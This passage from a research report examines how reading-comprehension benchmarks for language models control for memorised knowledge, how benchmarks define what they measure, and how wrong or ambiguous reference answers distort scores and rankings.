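The team also gave seven models passages in which only some of the details were invented. Accuracy was usually lowest when 50–80% of the details were invented, then recovered by less than one point when all of them were. Claude, for example, scored 91.88% at 80% and 92.30% at 100%. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, accuracy should have fallen steadily as the invented share grew. One possible reason for the recovery is that partly invented passages make false statements about real people and places, which conflict with what the model has learned, and fully invented passages avoid this. The recoveries may be due to chance, but replacing every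 detail seems safer if the aim is to measure reading without such conflicts.

Models did not consistently abstain more readily from unanswerable questions when they had no memory to fall back on. On the unanswerable reasoning questions, four models did better with invented passages and five did worse, with changes ranging from a gain of 4.2 points to a loss of 5.5.

More reasoning did not close the gap either. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering:

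| Reasoning effort | Real passages | Invented passages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

Accuracy on both kinds of passage rose at medium effort, then lost some of that gain at high effort. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds was significant at every setting, but the differences between settings could be due to chance.

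### Other ways to control for memory

MemoReason develops an older method called entity substitution, which replaces a name in a passage with another name. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, changed only the answer. In a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, a model still answered "Germany". They tested only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change, and calculated:

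memorisation ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

For a model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on its training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On familiar answers, the ratio rose with model size, from below 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Adding substituted passages to the training data reduced the ratio on the training questions to 2.6%.

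The memorisation ratio leaves out answers that are neither old nor new, so it can't be compared directly with MemoReason's figures. The training also differed. Longpre and colleagues' models were trained on many of the original questions and answers, while MemoReason's general models had probably been trained on the articles but not the questions.

Researchers still use entity substitution. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, used it to build a test in which models answer, refuse or report a conflict between documents. To check for leaks, they ran 16 models without any documents. The models scored 24–36%, close to the 33% expected by chance. But a model that responds the same way every time would also score 33%, so counting how often a model gives the substituted answer would be more informative.

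*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) also paired real and invented versions, but its results differ from MemoReason's. The team took facts from Wikidata, changed the names and dates, and had a language model write documents from the altered facts. They then produced a matching set with the real details restored. Without the documents, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of about 20 on the real questions and almost zero on the invented ones. With the right documents, both models did at least as well on the invented questions as on the real ones.

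The difference may arise because both sets of documents in SynthWorlds were newly written, while most of MemoReason's real passages come from Wikipedia. Models may have memorised Wikipedia's wording, so part of MemoReason's gap could come from familiar wording rather than familiar facts. Comparing the original Wikipedia passages with newly worded versions of the same facts would test this.

Other datasets use invented events as well as invented names. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to create 15 series of ten news events, along with articles and questions about them. A story with new names could still follow a real one, so after each event GPT-4o proposed several incompatible continuations, one of which was chosen at random. Even so, without seeing any articles, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of a sample of questions that combine two facts, when guessing would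 get 25%. On questions about lengths of time, it got 24.4%.

Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions. They suspect that a language model can partly predict text written by a similar model, which would be a new artefact. MemoReason should be less affected because a language model supplied only the invented names, not the surrounding sentences or the new numbers.

For CL-bench, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had human experts prepare 500 texts, including the legal system of an invented country and the rules of new games. Some of the material is invented, some altered, and some real but obscure or very recent. Without the texts, one model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so memory is not enough. With the texts, the best of the ten models in the main test solved 23.7%. CL-bench has no matching real texts for comparison, so it is unclear whether the models failed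 because the material was unfamiliar or because the tasks were difficult.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, measure a model's knowledge rather than trying to make that knowledge useless. They first ask 3,629 questions about news events without a passage, to see which ones each model can answer from memory. They then repeat the questions with a true passage, a false one or one that lacks the answer. When GPT-5.1 could use both the passage and its own knowledge, it gave the false passage's answer for 42.7% of events from before its knowledge cutoff, but 92.0% of events from after it. It seems to have avoided many of the false answers about earlier events because it could answer those questions from memory.

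Lai and Huang count an answer that accepts a false passage as an error, while Longpre and colleagues count it as a success. The answer "Taiwan" would therefore be marked wrong in FutureBench but right in the 2021 study. Instructions also affect which source a model uses. Lai and Huang told o4-mini to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. On the older events, this instruction raised the share of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%. A dataset that includes such conflicts should tell the model which source to follow.

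### What pairing costs

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted MemoReason's labels, rules, questions and answers, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed correction. The work took about 200 hours, or two hours per text, compared with about 20 hours per text for CL-bench. A later audit found 15 more subtly faulty questions, which the team corrected. Checking matters because an error in a template can affect all ten invented versions.

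Once a template is correct, a program can produce new versions with little extra work. This gives some protection against contamination, but the template stays the same when the names and numbers change. A model trained on the Velanthor question could learn which two years to subtract, even if a new version uses different years.

The invented passages can also read oddly. The Velanthor passage calls the Sovereign Pact Stability Council "a semi-presidential system", which suits a republic better than a council. OLMo-3-7B-Think answered correctly, but its written reasoning included the possibility that 1949 was a typo. Such oddities could explain part of the gap between real and invented passages.

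People also do worse on substituted text. In Longpre and colleagues' study, human graders found the expected answer in 91% of the original passages, but in only 82% of the passages where the original answer had been replaced with another of the same type. Having people answer questions about both versions of MemoReason's passages would show how much of the models' drop might come from how the altered passages are written.

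### Whether readers should use what they know

A broader objection is that people use prior knowledge whenever they read. In the psychologist Walter Kintsch's model, described in *The role text structure inference skill plays for eighth graders’ expository text*, readers combine the text with inferences based on what they already know. *When all children comprehend* explains that prior knowledge helps readers fill gaps in a story and make sense of ambiguous information. A reader who understands a passage about France better than one about Velanthor may therefore be reading normally, and a test that removes familiar subjects may leave out part of comprehension.

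The working definition in this report's first section is narrower. It requires an answer to depend on the passage, but it doesn't require readers to ignore everything they know. A reader of the Velanthor passage still needs to know what a liberation is and how to count the years between two dates. MemoReason removes only knowledge about particular people, places and events. That knowledge can help someone follow a real passage, and the definition allows this as long as the knowledge doesn't override what the passage says.

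How much a system should rely on the passage also depends on the task. A system answering questions about a contract should follow its terms even if they are unusual, but a fact-checking system should notice the error if a passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Sun, Bai and Dredze, in *Task Matters*, criticise earlier work for assuming that systems should always rely on the passage. Jiang and Ferraro, in *Beyond Math*, argue that understanding a story requires background knowledge, so memory should be constrained rather than eliminated.

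Dataset makers can measure knowledge and reading separately. For each text in *PoTeC*, the German eye-tracking collection, experts wrote comprehension questions that need no background knowledge and background questions that the text cannot answer. A dataset for language models could similarly test what a model knows without any text, then test the model on real and invented versions of the passage.

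## Stating what a dataset measures and checking its answer key

Whether readers should use background knowledge depends on what a dataset's makers want to measure. If they don't say, nobody can tell whether a model that answers from memory should count as passing. A score can also mislead if some of the reference answers are wrong. Two studies from 2025 looked for these problems in existing benchmarks.

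### The review of 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability or trait the test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality traits. Reading comprehension can't be observed directly either. A high score on SQuAD shows that a system can find the spans that crowdworkers highlighted, but it takes further argument to conclude that the system understands what it reads.

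Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark makers supply this argument. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522. A team of 29 experts then narrowed the set to 445 by hand and answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

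| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this ability | 53.4% |
| Reuses items from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

About half of the definitions were contested. The paper reports 47.8%, but the counts in its appendix (225 contested and 203 widely agreed) suggest about 53%.

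These figures describe what benchmark makers reported, and a benchmark with a clear definition can still have bad questions. The coding also involved judgement, and when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The review ends with eight recommendations. The table applies them to SQuAD 2.0.

| Recommendation | SQuAD 2.0 | Possible improvement |
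|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Answer from a paragraph, or abstain if it has no answer | State what spans can't test, such as the author's purpose |
| Measure only that ability | One score combines answering and abstaining | Report the two separately |
| Choose representative items | The question writers could see the paragraph | Add questions from people who want to know the answer |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Its makers compared scores with those on SQuAD 1.1 | Say which artefacts the old questions bring with them |
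| Prepare for contamination | The test questions are secret, but the passages are from Wikipedia | Add invented passages |
| Use statistics | With 11,873 development questions, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about half a point | Publish the margin with each score |
| Analyse errors | Its makers checked how often wrong answers were the planned plausible ones | Separate misreadings from faulty reference answers |
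| Justify the claim of validity | Unanswerable questions make guessing risky | Test whether scores predict performance in real use |

Bean and colleagues did the same for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its makers say the problems are difficult partly because they require reading comprehension, so Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much each problem relies on each skill. Such ratings would also help with DROP, where a wrong answer may come from misreading or miscalculation.

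The recommendations rest on the reviewers' judgement. They did not test whether benchmarks that follow them predict real performance better than those that don't.

### What a comprehension test should cover

The first recommendation is hard to apply to reading, because researchers disagree about what comprehension is. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, start from Kintsch's psychological model, which has three levels. They illustrate the model with a story about a princess who climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep, then walks to a forest.

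| Level | What the reader works out | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Surface structure | The words and grammar of a sentence | Who climbed out? |
| Textbase | How statements relate to each other | Where did the princess go after escaping? |
| Situation model | A coherent picture of what is happening | What if her mother had been awake? |

Sugawara and colleagues argue that most datasets hardly test the third level. They suggest asking the same question about several versions of a passage, each describing a slightly different situation. For the museum passage, one could ask, "Could visitors to the museum have watched Neil Armstrong's Moon landing live?" They could not, because the landing was in 1969 and the museum opened no earlier than 1971. In a version where Ada Brandt founded it in 1967, they might have. No sentence in the passage gives the answer, so a reader has to place both events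 on one timeline.

They also want evidence that a system reached its answer in the intended way. A system could answer the question about where the princess went by looking for a place name. A dataset could first ask who escaped and from where, and give credit only if all the answers are right.

Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, propose a definition based on questions instead of a theory of reading: a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They say that most datasets test only who did what to whom within a sentence, and they want more questions about how sentences fit together, what a text implies and what its author is trying to achieve. For example, someone who reads that Bill loves Mary, and that Mary has just learned she has cancer, should realise that Bill will be sad.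 They would leave out questions that need an unrelated fact, such as the population of a country that the passage only mentions.

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, object that collecting varied or difficult questions is too haphazard. People rarely ask about what seems obvious to them, such as whether a museum's main hall is inside the museum, even if a machine might get it wrong. Dunietz and colleagues would first list what a reader should know after reading. For stories, the list covers where things are, when events happen, what causes them and why the characters act as they do. If a dog runs indoors when it starts to rain, a reader should know that the dog wants to stay dry and that being indoors will keep it dry.

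On this view, the number of reasoning steps a question requires is a poor guide to its value. A system that assesses legal claims needs to get the facts of the case right, whether they are stated outright or take several inferences.

Nobody has a satisfactory account of how people extract meaning from a text, so Gardner and colleagues chose a working definition of comprehension, which they admit is imperfect, rather than wait for a full one. The history of SQuAD partly supports that choice. Researchers had not agreed on what comprehension is when SQuAD appeared, yet Miller and colleagues found that progress on it carried over to other kinds of text. But SQuAD's scores did not show whether systems could abstain or calculate, which later datasets tested.

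The two positions are closer than they look, because Dunietz and colleagues define only a minimum, and only for stories. Bean and colleagues suggest that where no definition is agreed, benchmark makers should say what the ability is not. Saying that recalling an answer from memory is not reading, for example, is enough to justify tests with the passage hidden. Deciding which questions to write, however, seems to require a list of content like the one for stories.

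### Whether comprehension shows up in the scores

Scores can provide some evidence about construct validity. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If two reading datasets ranked models no more similarly than a reading dataset and a maths test did, the scores would provide little evidence that the datasets measured reading in particular.

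Kearns discusses a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that seemed to find a separate ability of this kind. They analysed the scores of 29 language models and identified three underlying factors, one of which they called "Comprehension". But tests of general knowledge and everyday reasoning also contributed to this factor, and it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Kearns thinks the factor was probably a stand-in for model size.

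The evidence for this is indirect. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 other tasks, such as counting objects and detecting sarcasm, none of them a standard test of reading a passage. A statistical model that accounted for size described those scores more simply, but its advantage in predicting scores on new tasks was not statistically significant. It therefore remains unclear whether reading comprehension is separable from general ability in language models.

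### Cleaning fifteen benchmarks

A well-defined test still needs a correct answer key, the full set of reference answers. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked fifteen older benchmarks on which models had reached high scores. They wanted to produce "platinum" versions with so few faults that a reliable model should score 100%. Three of the benchmarks test reading, and the others cover maths, logic, tables, pronouns and images.

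For most of the benchmarks, the team gave each question to several leading language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Faulty questions tend to be among those that models appear to get wrong, which is a problem for difficulty filters but makes this an efficient way to find them.

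The table shows the results for the reading datasets. The team took a random sample of 250 questions from each and tested 24 models. The last column is the average error rate on the remaining questions.

| Dataset | Removed | Answer corrected | Left | Fall in number of model errors | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66 | 6 | 184 | 91% | 1.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86 | 4 | 164 | 82% | 6.0% |
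| DROP | 41 | 6 | 209 | 77% | 3.1% |

The reading datasets lost 16–34% of their questions, while no other text benchmark lost more than 14%. Some of the original reference answers were plainly wrong. One HotpotQA question asks which river a large African bovine bathes in, and the reference answer was "Buffalo". A DROP question asks how many days a fair lasted if it ran from 17 to 22 November, and the reference answer was five instead of six.

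Vendrow and colleagues attribute the fall in errors to faults in the benchmarks, but this probably overstates the effect of the faults. Removing a question also removed every model's errors on it from the count, including any real misreadings. They inspected only questions that some model had failed, so removing questions could only make the sample easier. The method could also understate the effect, because it misses a faulty question if every model gives the expected answer.

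The remaining errors are more informative, because the team checked each one. No model got all 164 SQuAD 2.0 questions right. One passage says contractors have utility lines marked before they dig a foundation, which makes damage less likely. When asked what digging a foundation prevents damage to, 20 models answered with utility lines or similar. They should have abstained, because the marking prevents the damage, not the digging.

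A DROP question asked which of two events happened second, the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Nine models correctly placed the blockade first, then gave it as their answer. The team generated 100 similar questions, and three of the models got more than 85% of them wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These models apparently put the events in the right order but then chose the wrong one for the question. In the original dataset, it would have been easy to dismiss this pattern as more incorrect labels.

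All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date. The samples are also small, so a model with no errors on 184 questions could still have a true error rate of about 1.6%.

### How wrong labels affect rankings

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong reference answer. System A gives the true answer to 96% of the questions and system B to 99%, so A makes 40 mistakes and B makes 10. Their scores depend on how many of A's mistakes happen to match the wrong reference answers:

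| Situation | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| All reference answers are right | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| 50 are wrong, and mistakes are spread evenly but never match them | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| 50 are wrong, and 15 of A's mistakes match them | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 50 are wrong, and 25 of A's mistakes match them | 96.0% | 94.0% |

In the last two rows, all of B's mistakes are on questions with correct reference answers. If x of A's mistakes match wrong reference answers, A gets 950 − (40 − x) of the correctly labelled questions right and gains another x points from the matching mistakes. Its total is 910 + 2x, while B's is 940. The two tie when x is 15, and A scores higher when x is larger.

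Wrong labels unrelated to the systems' mistakes thus don't change the ranking and barely narrow the gap between the scores. But they hide how much more reliable B is. B makes a quarter as many mistakes as A but appears to make about two thirds as many. To overtake B, A would have to share the answer key's errors, which could happen if A had trained on data from the same annotators or had memorised the key. Vendrow and colleagues cite research by Northcutt and colleagues showing that label errors can lead people to choose a weaker model.

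In the three reading samples, the team found wrong reference answers for only about 2% of the questions. Ambiguous questions were a bigger problem. If several answers are reasonable but the answer key lists only one, a system can gain points by guessing which one the annotator preferred.

### Whether to remove ambiguous questions

Removing ambiguous questions makes the remaining errors easier to interpret, but it can also remove good questions. For example, Vendrow and colleagues removed a SQuAD 2.0 question that asks what an edict did for the Huguenots (French Protestants). According to the passage, the edict gave Protestants equality and some religious and political freedom, but kept Catholicism as the state religion and discouraged new Protestant churches in Catholic areas. A good answer has to weigh the concessions against the limits. They removed the question because it has no clear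 set of acceptable answers, which is a problem with the scoring more than with the question.

Datasets that keep only questions with short, undisputed answers will contain few questions about implications, motives or an author's purpose. Sugawara, Gardner and Dunietz and their colleagues wanted more of these questions. Filtering questions this way can therefore improve the answer key while making the dataset a less complete test of comprehension.

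Removing questions can also leave too little difference between models' scores. The AI company Imbue removed ambiguous, subjective and mislabelled questions from 11 public multiple-choice datasets. All six models it tested, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4o, scored high on the remaining questions. The scores alone don't show whether faulty questions had caused most of the earlier errors or the cleaning had removed the questions that needed the most careful reading.

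Dataset makers should correct wrong reference answers and remove questions that make no sense. If a question has several good answers, they can list them all, as Vendrow and colleagues did when the list was short. For more open questions, people or a language model can judge the answers, as a model did for MemoReason. If careful readers still disagree about an answer, it seems better to keep the question in a separate group and report how the readers' answers were divided. Dataset makers should also inspect a random sample of the questions that every model got right, because checking only the failures misses mistakes that the models share with the answer key.
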